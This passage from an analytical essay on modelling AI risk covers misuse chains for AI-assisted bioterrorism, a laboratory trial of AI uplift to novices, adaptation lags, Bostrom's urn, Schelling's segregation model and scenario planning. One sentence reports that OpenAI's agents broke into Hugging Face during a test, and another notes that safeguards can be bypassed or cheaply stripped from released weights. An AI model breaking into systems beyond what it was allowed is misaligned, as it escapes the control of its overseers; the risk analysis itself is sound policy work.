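The abstract also reports that, when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit. Montague (2023) relies on the same idea in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*. He claims that one step towards a biological catastrophe is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the steps before it, and that neither AI nor recent biotechnology makes it easier. If he is right, only those with very large resources could carry out a high-consequence attack, and governments should look for the few big programmes that could attempt one instead of restricting access for everybody. He bases his claims on general reasoning about how engineers develop and test things, and acknowledges that he is reasoning without empirical data.

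Many of the specialists interviewed for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) disagree with Montague. They said that no single hard step would block every attempt, and that removing any one barrier would not make success certain. They compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. On this view, the main worry is AI that helps at several stages, because the gains multiply, whereas on Montague's view most of those gains would not make an attempt more likely to succeed. A chain model makes this disagreement easy to state but does not resolve it, because both sides can use the same model.

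(Montague also describes Sandberg and Nelson as having argued that the many small actors make up the bulk of the danger. Their abstract reaches that conclusion only when there are few steps, and otherwise says roughly the opposite.)

### When the same people pass every stage

In the formula, each chance applies to people who have already passed the earlier stages. Researchers often instead test a separate group on each stage, or let everyone attempt every stage, and then multiply the pass rates. This is correct if success at one stage is unrelated to success at the next, but talent and persistence probably help at every stage.

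Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 attackers are talented and pass any stage 55% of the time, while the other 900 pass 5% of the time. The average pass rate across all 1,000 is still 10% for each stage. But of the 100 people who get past the first stage, 55 are talented, and they are much more likely to pass the second. About 17 people finish, compared with one in the original example.

Correlation between stages can also reduce the effect of AI. In the most extreme case, 100 people can complete all three stages and the other 900 can complete none, so 100 succeed. If AI raises the number who can complete all three from 100 to 140, the number who succeed rises by a factor of 1.4. If the stages were independent, the same increase at each stage would raise it by a factor of about 2.7 (1.4 cubed). An analyst who treats correlated stages as independent may therefore underestimate the number of attacks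 and overestimate how much AI multiplies it.

### More attempts and very large harms

N is the simplest part of the model and often the least certain. Tripling the number of people who try triples the number of successes, as in the last row of the first table. AI could raise N without improving anyone's chance of success, for example by making a kind of attack look easier than it is.

For some attacks, N should count attempts, because one person can make many. Someone with a 0.1% chance per attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses AI to automate deceptive emails aimed at particular people. The criminal could send far more emails, even if each were no more convincing than before.

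To estimate total harm, a modeller then multiplies the number of successful attacks by the average damage each one does. This average can mislead when a few attacks do most of the damage. Suppose that 99 in 100 successful attacks kill 100 people each, and one in 100 kills a million. The average is about 10,100 deaths, roughly 100 times the toll of a typical attack. A government that had seen only ten successful attacks would probably (about nine times in ten) have seen none of the large ones, and would then estimate the average at 100.

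Risk analysts often draw a curve showing the probability that harm exceeds each level in a given period. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes such curves. Ten attacks a year that kill 100 people each and a 0.1% yearly chance of an attack that kills a million both have an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. Their curves look different because only the second has any chance of exceeding 10,000 deaths. A health service might plan mainly for the first and a national security council for the second. The National Academies also warn that such an analysis can contain large uncertainties and depend on its assumptions, and that the curve only partly reflects these.

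### A chain with estimates in it

Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, filled in a chain of this kind for one narrow threat, epidemics that individuals or very small groups cause on purpose. His model multiplies six factors:

- how many people have the education and money to attempt it
- what share of them could do the technical work
- what share would get past real-world obstacles, including the police
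- what share would want to try
- the chance that an attack spreads into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

He estimates the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. He then supposes that AI enables an extra ten in every hundred science graduates to do the technical work, and helps people to plan. With no new safeguards, the estimate rises to 1.0%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. The central estimate of deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Most years would have none, but he thinks an epidemic of this sort would kill between 100,000 and 10 million people.

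In his figures, the number of people able to carry out such an attack grows elevenfold, but the yearly chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly able people come from groups that he thinks are less inclined, per person, to try. AI changes the mix of attackers as well as their number, so multiplying everything by a single uplift factor would have given the wrong answer.

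The ranges are far wider than AI's estimated effect. The upper end of the first range is 70 times its lower end, while the estimated effect is a factor of seven. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave similar central estimates, of 0.1% rising to 0.6%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, although they had seen his model and reasoning. He rates the evidence as strong for the number of people with the means, but weak for technical success, the wish to try and the chance of an epidemic. Tests of AI systems can improve the estimate of technical success, but they provide very little information about how many people want to cause an epidemic.

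### How long a dangerous ability stays rare

The chain describes a single moment, while a second kind of misuse model adds time. An ability first appears in the most advanced AI systems, which a few companies control. After a lag, the same ability appears in cheaper systems, or in versions whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Meanwhile, society builds defences. If the defences take D months from the ability's first appearance and the lag is L months, society is exposed for D − L months, or not at all if D is smaller than L.

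In an invented example, the lag is 12 months and the defences take 18, which leaves six months of exposure. If the lag shrinks to six months, the exposure doubles to a year. Holding back the release of the weights lengthens the lag, and funding the defences early shortens the time they take. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the lag an adaptation buffer, a helpful name because it describes the time as something to use.

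Falling costs are one reason the lag ends. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), whose work Bernardi and colleagues draw on, distinguish two effects of more efficient training: an access effect, where more people can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, where those who could already afford it get better performance for the same money. So the biggest developers will usually reach a dangerous ability first, which gives everyone else some warning.

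Bernardi and colleagues give figures that can be used to estimate how long a group with less money would take to match the leader. In 2020 the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. By 2022 the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that sum. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the leader's budget is two years behind, and a group with a hundredth is four years behind. The 17-month takeoff calculation starts with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. At that faster rate, the cost falls tenfold in about 15 months, and an intelligence explosion would shorten the lag further. These estimates apply only if the group trains its own model rather than using one that has been released or stolen. A week after Meta gave researchers access to its Llama model, the weights were on the open internet.

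Society is not fully protected during the lag either. Bernardi and colleagues point out that users can sometimes get round a company's safeguards without having the weights, and that small teams who do have them can often remove the safeguards cheaply. Some misuse can therefore begin on the first day. However, attackers also need time to learn what a new system can do for them, which the simple version leaves out. Defences rarely arrive all at once, so D is better understood as the time until they are good enough, and people will disagree about when that is.

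Bernardi and colleagues divide the defences by where they act. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. Against the deceptive emails, a company could use three measures that each reduce a different factor in the chain. It could make its employees' contact details harder to find, to lower the number of attempts; train staff to recognise such messages, to lower the chance that an attempt succeeds; and plant false documents among the real ones, to limit the harm if someone gets in. These measures work whichever AI system the criminal used, so they remain useful after the ability has spread.

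### Bostrom's urn

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the most abstract model of misuse, with no stages or lag. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are inventions with mixed effects. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. People have not drawn a black ball so far, but they keep drawing and have no way to put a ball back.

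If each draw has a chance q of being black, the chance of drawing no black ball in n draws is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q were 1%, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of drawing no black ball in a hundred draws would be 37%. Bostrom gives no value for q, and it could hardly be estimated from history. A thousand safe draws would be unsurprising if q were one in a million, but would still happen 37% of the time if q were one in a thousand. A record of safe draws is also weak evidence because a civilisation that had drawn a black ball would not be around to count its draws.

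The kind of black ball most relevant to misuse is an invention that makes every stage in the chain of an enormously destructive attack easy for a very large number of people. N is then large enough for somebody to succeed, even if hardly anyone wants to use the invention. Bostrom uses "by default" to mean in a world with limited policing, weak global governance and people with all sorts of motives. He also considers much stronger preventive policing and global governance as ways of changing that default. The urn model doesn't help in judging whether such drastic measures are justified, since that depends on how likely a black ball is and what the policing would do to everyone else. It does make clear that a long run of survivable inventions is weak evidence about the next one.

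### Finding out whether the numbers are right

An official who hears that AI "can help" with an attack needs to know which part of the chain the claim is about. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts the evidence into three stages. Plausibility is whether a system can do a harmful task at all. Performance is how well it does the task, including whether it improves on other methods. Observed use is whether people actually use it for that task. The framework covers how likely misuse is, but not how severe it would be. CSET published a short version for policymakers.

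To test plausibility, experts usually try to get the system to misbehave before its release. If they succeed, this shows only that AI's contribution at some stage may be above zero, not how large the uplift is, because a search engine might have done as well. A failure is hard to interpret, since a better prompt or more tools might have worked. Goldstein and Sastry suggest allowing a safety margin by treating a system that comes close to doing a dangerous task as plausibly able to do it. They also note that a company's employees may have reasons to play down what they find.

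Performance tests come closest to measuring the uplift used in the model. Observed use can show whether attackers choose AI in practice, which is relevant to N. But people who misuse AI usually try to hide it, so the cases that investigators find are probably not typical.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest performance test of this kind in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work either with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the models' safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone on demanding biology tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The main measure was how many of them completed a core sequence of three tasks.

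Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A headline saying the trial found no uplift would be accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean the trial had shown there was none.

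Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial. They estimate that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish. This is evidence of a modest benefit, though it would be stronger if they had planned the pooled analysis in advance.

The invented example applied an uplift of 1.4 at each of three stages, which produced 2.7 successes. The trial does not support cubing the uplift in this way. For the three-task sequence, the same statistical model gives an uplift of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, and 1.4 cubed lies outside that interval. Perhaps the same able people tended to pass every task, as in the correlated case above, or perhaps AI helped less with those three tasks than with a typical one. Either way, someone who has an estimate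 for the whole sequence should use it instead of the cube. The invented example would then have about 1.3 successes, and anything from 0.7 to 2.4 would fit the data.

The trial is also relevant to the scenario from Righetti, one of its senior authors, in which AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who can do the technical work. The trial found no rise close to that size, but it did not quite rule one out. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the top of the interval for the main comparison, a ratio of 2.62, would put the rate with AI at about 17%. The trial is only a loose test of his scenario, because most participants were still undergraduates and did different tasks from those in the scenario.

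Some features of the trial made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the separate tasks. Other features may have led to an underestimate of what AI can do. Participants had four hours of training in using it, and two fifths of those with AI never showed it an image of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

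The trial measured uplift at only one time, so it cannot show how fast uplift is rising or what later models do. If the length of job that AI systems could manage was still doubling every three months, it had roughly quadrupled by the time the paper appeared, six months after the last session. That measure may not track help with laboratory work, where much of the difficulty is manual. Even so, later models may make fewer of the errors that held participants back on one of the tasks, and later users may be better at asking for help. If the trial had found a large uplift, that would have been a reason to worry about later models too, since new models seldom lose abilities that old ones had. A small or uncertain uplift in mid-2025 is much weaker evidence about a model released a year later, so a government that wants to know the uplift from that model will have to pay for another trial.

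## What a model can show when the dynamics are poorly known

Estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold, and the laboratory trial with novices left open whether AI had cut their success rate or doubled it. Nobody could responsibly forecast a takeoff or an attack from numbers like these. But *Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model, including explaining how something works, bounding what is plausible and deciding which data to collect. Plate tectonics, for instance, explains earthquakes, although geologists cannot use it to predict when or where the next one will strike.

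Epstein, who builds computer simulations of societies, also argues that people who distrust all models already use them. Anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is running a model in their head, with assumptions that nobody has written down or checked for consistency. A minister has a takeoff model of sorts if she expects AI progress to level off because progress in new technologies usually does. If she wrote it down, others could ask her what makes progress level off, and when.

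When the dynamics are poorly known, simple models of AI risk have four main uses: showing that an outcome is possible, finding the quantity it depends on, catching beliefs that contradict each other, and deciding what to measure next.

### Schelling's checkerboard

The economist Thomas Schelling built a famous model that is useful without predicting anything. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, asked what neighbourhoods form when members of two groups choose where to live and care who lives around them. Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, describes a version, from one of Schelling's later books, that anyone can try with a sheet of paper and two kinds of coin.

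The model starts with dimes and pennies scattered over an eight-by-eight grid, with some squares left empty. A coin stays where it is if at least a third of the coins on the adjacent squares, including the diagonal ones, are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition, and the process repeats until no coins are left to move. The coins very strongly tend to end up in sharply separate blocks. Sugden, an economist, repeated the exercise on a computer and got the same result. *The Math of Segregation*, in American Scientist, describes a version in which families who would be happy with an even mix end up in enclaves where about 80 per cent of their neighbours are of their own race.

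Suppose that each of a coin's eight neighbours is equally likely to be a dime or a penny. The coin then has fewer than three neighbours of its own kind, and has to move, only about one time in seven. But when a dime leaves an area full of pennies, any dimes beside its old square lose a neighbour of their own kind, and the pennies beside its new square gain a dime as a neighbour. Either change can reduce another coin's share of like neighbours to below a third, so a few moves can set off many others.

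A perfectly mixed board would also satisfy every coin. If dimes and pennies alternated on a full grid like the colours of a chessboard, a coin would match half its neighbours in the middle of the board, two fifths on an edge, and exactly a third in a corner. The preferences therefore allow an integrated city, but the moves seldom lead to one.

Schelling made modest claims for the exercise. He wrote that it could discredit propositions beginning "It stands to reason that", and persuade people that certain mechanisms could work. Sugden thinks Schelling had in mind the proposition that segregation this sharp requires either deliberate policy or strong prejudice. The coins are a counterexample to that proposition, but they are not evidence that any actual city became segregated in this way. Schelling (1971) begins his abstract by listing other causes of segregation, including the practices of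 organisations, and warns that one usually cannot infer people's motives from the overall pattern. A short online note, *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model extremely beautiful and says it has "absolutely nothing to do" with the origins of racial segregation in America. If that is right, the model is still a counterexample, but a city that used it to choose a housing policy would be addressing the wrong cause.

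### Showing that an outcome is possible

The simple takeoff equation provides a similar counterexample to the plausible claim that progress must slow down as ideas get harder to find. In the 17-month calculation, each doubling of software quality makes further improvement about twice as hard, yet progress speeds up because the artificial workforce grows fast enough to more than make up for it. The opposite claim, that a machine able to design a better machine must set off an explosion, is also false, as the example of gains that halve each round showed.

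A possibility of this sort is more useful if it still holds when the model changes. Sugden says theorists want to know which assumptions a result depends on. He is fairly confident that Schelling's result would hold on a board of triangles or hexagons, because the squares seem to have nothing to do with it. In the takeoff equation, the possibility of acceleration doesn't depend on the odd-looking value of 1.40 for λ, since a lower λ with a lower β can give the same r. It does depend on the assumption about chips, because a fixed stock of chips may stop the loop altogether if researchers have to test their ideas at nearly full scale. So the model shows that software progress could accelerate if cleverer experiments can make up for scarce chips, and leaving out that condition overstates the result.

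Some results of the equation are artefacts. It implies infinite progress within 19 months as rigorously as it implies acceleration, but hardly anyone believes in infinite progress. Sugden uses credibility to distinguish artefacts from other results. He compares a good model to a realistic novel, whose characters never existed but behave as such people might. To be credible, a model's assumptions should fit together and agree with what people know about causes in the real world.

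Schelling's coins do well on this test because most readers know what it is like to be the odd one out at a table. Nobody has worked in a laboratory with a million artificial researchers, so readers of a takeoff model have much less experience to check it against. Specialists who use AI in research every day have somewhat more, but they would still have to extrapolate a long way. The stages of the misuse chain are easier to recognise, and a police officer or a biologist can say whether a given stage resembles anything they have seen.

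Philosophers disagree about what makes such a model relevant to reality. Uskali Mäki holds that Schelling isolated one causal connection, between what individuals prefer and where they end up living, by excluding others such as zoning and big differences in income. Sugden objects that nobody could arrive at a checkerboard by taking things away from a real city. He argues that Schelling invented a parallel world, and that readers have to judge whether real cities are similar enough to it to behave the same way, much as they might judge whether what happened in Baltimore will happen in Cleveland.

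Each account fits part of the takeoff model. Holding the stock of chips fixed is an isolation, since a company could in principle stop buying chips and carry on with its research. Treating software quality as a single number is an invention, because nobody knows how to measure it on one scale. If a critic objects to the fixed chips, the modeller can add chip purchases back in, as Davidson did in his larger 2023 model. A critic who doubts that software quality is one quantity is much harder to satisfy.

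*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) draws a related distinction between toy models that belong to a well-confirmed theory and those that stand alone. Both kinds are extremely simple, highly idealised models meant to give individual scientists understanding. The first kind can, under certain conditions, help them understand how something actually happens, while the second sometimes helps them understand only how it could happen. Fermi's k is of the first kind, because physicists had nuclear theory and measurements to support it. Researchers have fitted the takeoff equation to data on software progress, but only from years when people did nearly all the research, so for an intelligence explosion it is closer to a model that stands alone.

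A modeller can also make an outcome look possible by choosing assumptions just because they produce it. In *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling*, Sugden (2023) criticises economists who start from an observed pattern and look for assumptions, however unrealistic, that reproduce it within their usual framework. Sugden thinks these exercises have little or no scientific value. Someone who wanted an explosion by 2030 could work backwards in the same way to values of λ and β that produce one. To guard against this, an official can ask where each parameter came from and whether the modeller chose it before seeing the result.

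### Finding the quantity it turns on

Epstein mentions the classic equations for epidemics, which are wrong in many details but from which generations of students have learned that an infection spreads only above a threshold. The corresponding lesson from the takeoff equation is that r has to exceed 1. Researchers can at least try to answer whether it does, which is harder with the vague question of whether AI will improve itself.

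The lesson holds only for a particular model and result. In Forethought's simulation, progress in the first year depends mostly on the initial eightfold jump in pace. An official who wants to know whether progress will keep accelerating should ask about r, but one planning for the first year after automation should probably ask about the jump.

The misuse chain does rather badly here because it multiplies its factors together. Halving any factor halves the result, so the formula by itself doesn't show which stage should take priority. To find that out, an analyst needs more information, such as the cost of making each stage harder or how attackers differ in skill. If the chain includes both weak and strong attackers, the number of stages becomes important because it determines which group is more likely to succeed.

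### Catching beliefs that contradict each other

A model can be useful for criticising an argument even when it predicts poorly. In *Economics*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018) suggest that this is one way economic theory is useful.

An official might believe that doubling research effort more than doubles software quality, that AI will soon do all the research with a workforce that grows in proportion to that quality, and that progress will continue at about today's pace. In the simple model, the first two beliefs imply that progress will accelerate, which contradicts the third. She could give up one of the beliefs, or she could reject the model, perhaps because she expects a shortage of chips. Any of these responses is reasonable, but each commits her to a claim that other people can examine.

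The misuse chain is better for checking whether beliefs are consistent than for finding a pivot. Suppose an analyst believes that 1,000 people a year attempt some attack, that each of its three independent stages has a one in ten chance of success, and that nobody has succeeded in the past ten years. The first two beliefs imply about one success a year. If successes occur independently, the chance of ten years without any is about one in 22,000. So probably fewer people try than the analyst thinks, or some stage is harder, or attacks have succeeded without anyone noticing. People can use this check without trusting the figures, because it only compares the analyst's beliefs with each other.

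The check cannot show who is right. Someone who thinks hardly anybody tries and someone who thinks thousands try but fail at one very hard stage will both pass it, even though they would want different policies.

### Deciding what to measure next

Epstein points out that scientists frequently build a model before they collect data, though people often assume the data come first. Physicists, for example, deduced the existence of radio waves from Maxwell's equations and only then went looking for them.

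When a model multiplies uncertain factors, it is fairly easy to work out which one most needs better measurement. Suppose an analyst knows two factors in a misuse chain to within a factor of two either way, but knows a third, the share of people who would want to attack, only to within a factor of 30. If the errors are independent, she knows the product to within a factor of about 34. Measuring the first two perfectly would reduce that only to 30, while measuring the third perfectly would reduce it to below three. Tests of AI systems reveal little about the third factor, so a government that pays only for such tests may end up with an overall estimate nearly as uncertain as before.

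The model helps show how much more data researchers would need to tell whether r is above 1. One of the estimates that Chan and colleagues cite has an interval from about 0.73 to 2.09. If the midpoint, 1.41, is right and the error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, as it usually does, about three times as much data of the same kind would raise the lower end above 1. However, this would not correct a fault in how the estimates count researchers. The money might be better spent on an experiment that gave similar research teams different amounts of staff and computing power and compared their progress.

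Some measurements are not worth making, even if they would greatly reduce uncertainty, because the result would not change the decision. If a government would fund better monitoring at either r = 0.8 or r = 1.5, it does not need to find out which value is right before funding it.

### Pindyck's and Thompson's objections

The economist Robert Pindyck argues that the models combining climate science with economics to estimate the damage from carbon emissions create an illusion of knowledge. Modellers choose some inputs more or less arbitrarily, he says, and these inputs have enormous effects on the results. His objection also applies to Forethought's simulation, where the chance of acceleration after the initial jump falls from about 60 per cent to 45 if the range for r is set slightly lower. The evidence hardly favours either range, but the choice between them determines whether a minister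 is told that acceleration is more likely than not.

Epstein's reply would be that the minister will use some model anyway, and that she can at least inspect an explicit one. He also says that models do not remove the need for judgement in policy. This is a good defence of writing assumptions down, but it does not fully answer Pindyck. A hunch doesn't come with a percentage, so the person who has it is less likely to mistake it for a measurement. (The next four words of almost any briefing, "according to the model", make the mistake easier still.)

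Pindyck's objection seems decisive against presenting such percentages as probabilities, but much weaker against the other uses. A counterexample needs only one coherent case, and a contradiction between someone's beliefs does not depend on having the right inputs. The objection has more force against using a model to decide what to measure, because that decision relies on a view of how uncertain each factor is, and the factor of 30 in the example above was a guess.

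Another mistake is to treat the model's world as though it were the real one. Erica Thompson, who studies how people use mathematical models, warns against this in *Escape from Model Land* (2022). Sugden's reading of another famous economic model, from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, shows how easily it happens. In Akerlof's model, sellers know more than buyers, so bad cars drive out good ones. Akerlof begins with real cars and real prices, then moves to an imaginary market in a sentence starting with "Suppose". He presents no evidence that sellers of nearly new cars know much more than buyers. Sugden, who greatly admires the paper, says economists often leave out the inference they need from model to world and rely on readers' intuition to supply it.

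In a takeoff paper, the same slip occurs when A, a variable in an equation, becomes "AI progress", and effective research labour becomes "researchers". Authors can reduce the risk by using separate terms for the model and the world, though this makes the paper somewhat harder to read. Showing that a real laboratory resembles the model would still require evidence from laboratories, because work inside the model cannot establish it.

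### AI as a normal technology

Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues suggest in *Economic Models as Analogies* (2013) that a model with false assumptions can serve as a "theoretical case". People reason from it by comparison, as they do from a past event or an experiment, and it has no special authority over those cases. If they are right, the takeoff model is one case to weigh against the history of technology, which some critics think is the better guide.

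In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same lag in AI. A survey in August 2024 found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

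Narayanan and Kapoor describe a feedback loop that ran slowly. AlphaZero took hours to learn games such as chess by playing against itself. Self-driving cars had a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but it took more than two decades because the danger of accidents limited how fast developers could expand each round. Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits of this kind wherever mistakes have serious consequences or AI has to learn from experiments on people.

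They reject fast takeoff, but say their argument about slow effects would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, so evidence that r is above 1 would not refute that argument. They mainly dispute the step from better software to a changed world, which the takeoff equation does not include. If they are right about that step, hospitals and law firms might keep changing at about their current speed even if research became ten times faster.

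Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic interventions based on the fear that people could not control a superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They would rather governments made reducing uncertainty a major goal and built up society's resilience. On this view, a model that shows only that an outcome is possible could do harm if it frightened a government into drastic measures.

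Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger on economic growth than on sudden harms. They hold that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not while companies develop it, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The constraints they describe, such as medical regulation and the slow reorganisation of firms, hold back lawful users much more than criminals. The adoption figures also describe the systems of 2024. More basically, they present slow change as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Someone could accept their median and still think there was a one-in-ten chance of much faster change, which would be more than enough reason to plan for it.

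### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Both kinds of model assume that the modeller knows what might happen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption fails for the most advanced AI. Medicines regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to detect it. With advanced AI, some harms have never occurred and nobody has thought of them.

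The difficulty shows up in a basic formula from insurance:

total loss by time t = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of harmful events up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. To use the formula, an analyst needs a probability distribution for the losses, which requires some idea of what the events are. The misuse chain has the same weakness, because an analyst can add up the expected attacks only from routes she has thought of, and each route she has missed makes the total too low.

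As a remedy, Carpenter and colleagues propose an exercise like one in which the US federal government asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta with the wind in a given direction. For AI, one group would regularly write detailed scenarios of catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how likely each was and what it would cost. Over time, fewer possible events would remain unimagined. They also expect the exercise to calm some fears, because a vague story often looks less likely once someone has to spell out every cause and every chance to intervene.

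Writing scenarios, as the proposal suggests, lengthens the list, although nobody can tell how much is still missing. The proposal deals less well with pricing, because underwriters have to guess the price of an event without precedent. If they give a precise figure, Pindyck's objection applies to them too.

### Planning without agreed probabilities

In their April 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues respond to these doubts by arguing that governments should ask how to prepare for a range of futures, rather than when human-level AI will arrive, and use forecasts to structure the scenarios. Like defence planners, governments should pick contingencies that are plausible, serious and hard to cope with, especially those for which nobody has prepared. Sarma and colleagues add that plans for an inconvenient scenario often prove useful in milder ones.

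They think some forecasts are more than stories, since trends in computing power and investment contain real predictive information. But they want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how AI abilities would develop under different levels of investment or different diplomatic agreements, so that officials can see what their choices would change. They also want different policies to respond to different evidence. Safety measures should depend on what AI systems can do, help for workers can depend on observed effects on jobs, and investment in innovation should continue whatever people believe about timelines.

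The approach still requires judgements about probability. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan but not for every war they can imagine, so they have already judged which wars are plausible. They can do this fairly well because they know the geography and the forces on each side. Officials deciding whether an intelligence explosion is plausible enough to prepare for must rely on takeoff models, historical comparisons and experts who disagree about both.

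How much this matters depends on the cost of preparing. Suppose that a severe restriction on AI research would cost 1 unit if AI turned out to be a normal technology, and would avert a loss of 20 units if there were a fast takeoff. The restriction is worth having on average if the chance of a fast takeoff is above about 5 per cent, or above a third if it would avert only 2 units. An official who adopts it without discussing probabilities is still assuming that the chance is high enough. If better monitoring costs only 0.01 units and also averts a loss of 20, it is worth having at any chance above about 0.05 per cent, so people who disagree strongly about takeoff can agree to pay for it. Scenario planning therefore works best for cheap measures that would be useful in many futures, and helps much less with the drastic ones that worry Narayanan and Kapoor.

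For costly measures, Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers, observable events that would make a government reconsider. Their examples are AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Whether a trigger leaves enough time depends on the speed of the process it is meant to detect. In the doubling example from the beginning, AI systems go from two-week jobs to year-long jobs in about 14 months if the length of job they can do doubles every three months, and in about 33 months if it doubles every seven. A law that takes two years to come into force would be ready in time only in the slower case. To have it ready in the faster case, the government would have to act when AI could do eight-hour jobs, which is where the example starts.

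Another problem with the second trigger is that the companies are best placed to know how much of their research AI does. Sarma and colleagues want companies to measure this in a standard way, but accept that a company might be reluctant to share a figure that could bring regulation or help its competitors. Until companies report the figure, a government that relies on this trigger may not find out when it has been reached.

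## How authors mark a model as an illustration

A model used as a counterexample or a consistency check is still useful when its inputs are doubtful, but only to readers who know that is its purpose. Readers cannot learn this from the equation, so authors have to signal it in other ways. Some write a disclaimer or present several scenarios side by side. Others omit the numbers, round them, move the technical parts to an appendix, or let readers change the inputs.

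### RAND's two worlds

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for RAND, compares two imagined economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI can replace both, and people can copy it as needed. Sytsma says he does not mean the scenarios as predictions. In the same paragraph, he reports that Agent World's economy could grow an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's.

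Sytsma's disclaimer prevents one misreading fairly well. A mixture of tools and agents in 2045 wouldn't prove him wrong, because he chose the two worlds as extremes and allows that a mixture may emerge. But readers still have a number and no guidance on how to use it. If the study only illustrates that agents could raise growth more than tools, it doesn't need the number, and the finding is close to an assumption. Sytsma himself calls the finding unsurprising, because slow human population growth holds back Tool World but not Agent World in his model. The study adds an estimate of the size of the gap, but the disclaimer makes it unclear how seriously to take that estimate.

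The size of the gap also depends on the choice of average. Sytsma ran the model many times with different inputs. The mean gap is 3.8 points, but the median is 2.6, and in about 2 per cent of runs Tool World grows faster. By 2045 Agent World's economy is nearly four times the size of Tool World's in the study's opening description, three times in its summary, and 3.6 times in its list of key findings. A steady gap of 3.8 points would make Agent World's economy only about twice the size of Tool World's after 20 years.

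The published multiples are probably larger because a few runs with explosive growth raise the average. Suppose there were two runs, and Tool World grew by 2 per cent a year in both. If Agent World grew by 2 per cent a year in one run and 9.6 per cent in the other, the average gap in annual growth would be 3.8 percentage points. Agent World would end up the same size as Tool World in the first run and 4.2 times as large in the second, or 2.6 times as large on average. An official who hears "four times" may well take it to be a typical outcome.

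Sytsma's more specific warnings are more useful than "not a prediction", which could go at the front of almost any model in this field. He warns that his model assumes the safety problems of autonomous AI are solved and there are no major transition costs. An official who knows that the model assumes safe AI has a reason not to count the extra growth as the reward for lifting restrictions, since lifting them would not make AI safe.

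### Several futures at once

Readers can easily reduce two scenarios to a single difference between them, but this is harder with a larger set. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has published five scenarios for advanced AI with two endings each. Someone who has read all ten endings is unlikely to think that the authors expect one in particular. Giving the same story two endings also shows that the early events do not settle the outcome, which is hard to convey in a story with one ending, even with many disclaimers.

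A set of scenarios does not indicate how likely each one is. Some readers may treat five scenarios as equally likely and give each a 20 per cent chance, though nobody has argued for that figure. Others may choose the one that seems most moderate, as though the authors had put the most likely outcome in the middle. The authors could add rough probabilities, but then they would be making forecasts.

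What the scenarios have in common is harder to notice than how they differ. Suppose investors keep paying for larger data centres in every scenario. The scenarios might differ in a dozen other ways and seem to cover a wide range of futures, but an official who read them all would be unprepared for a collapse in investment. She can guard against this by asking what stays the same in all of them.

### Boxes and arrows

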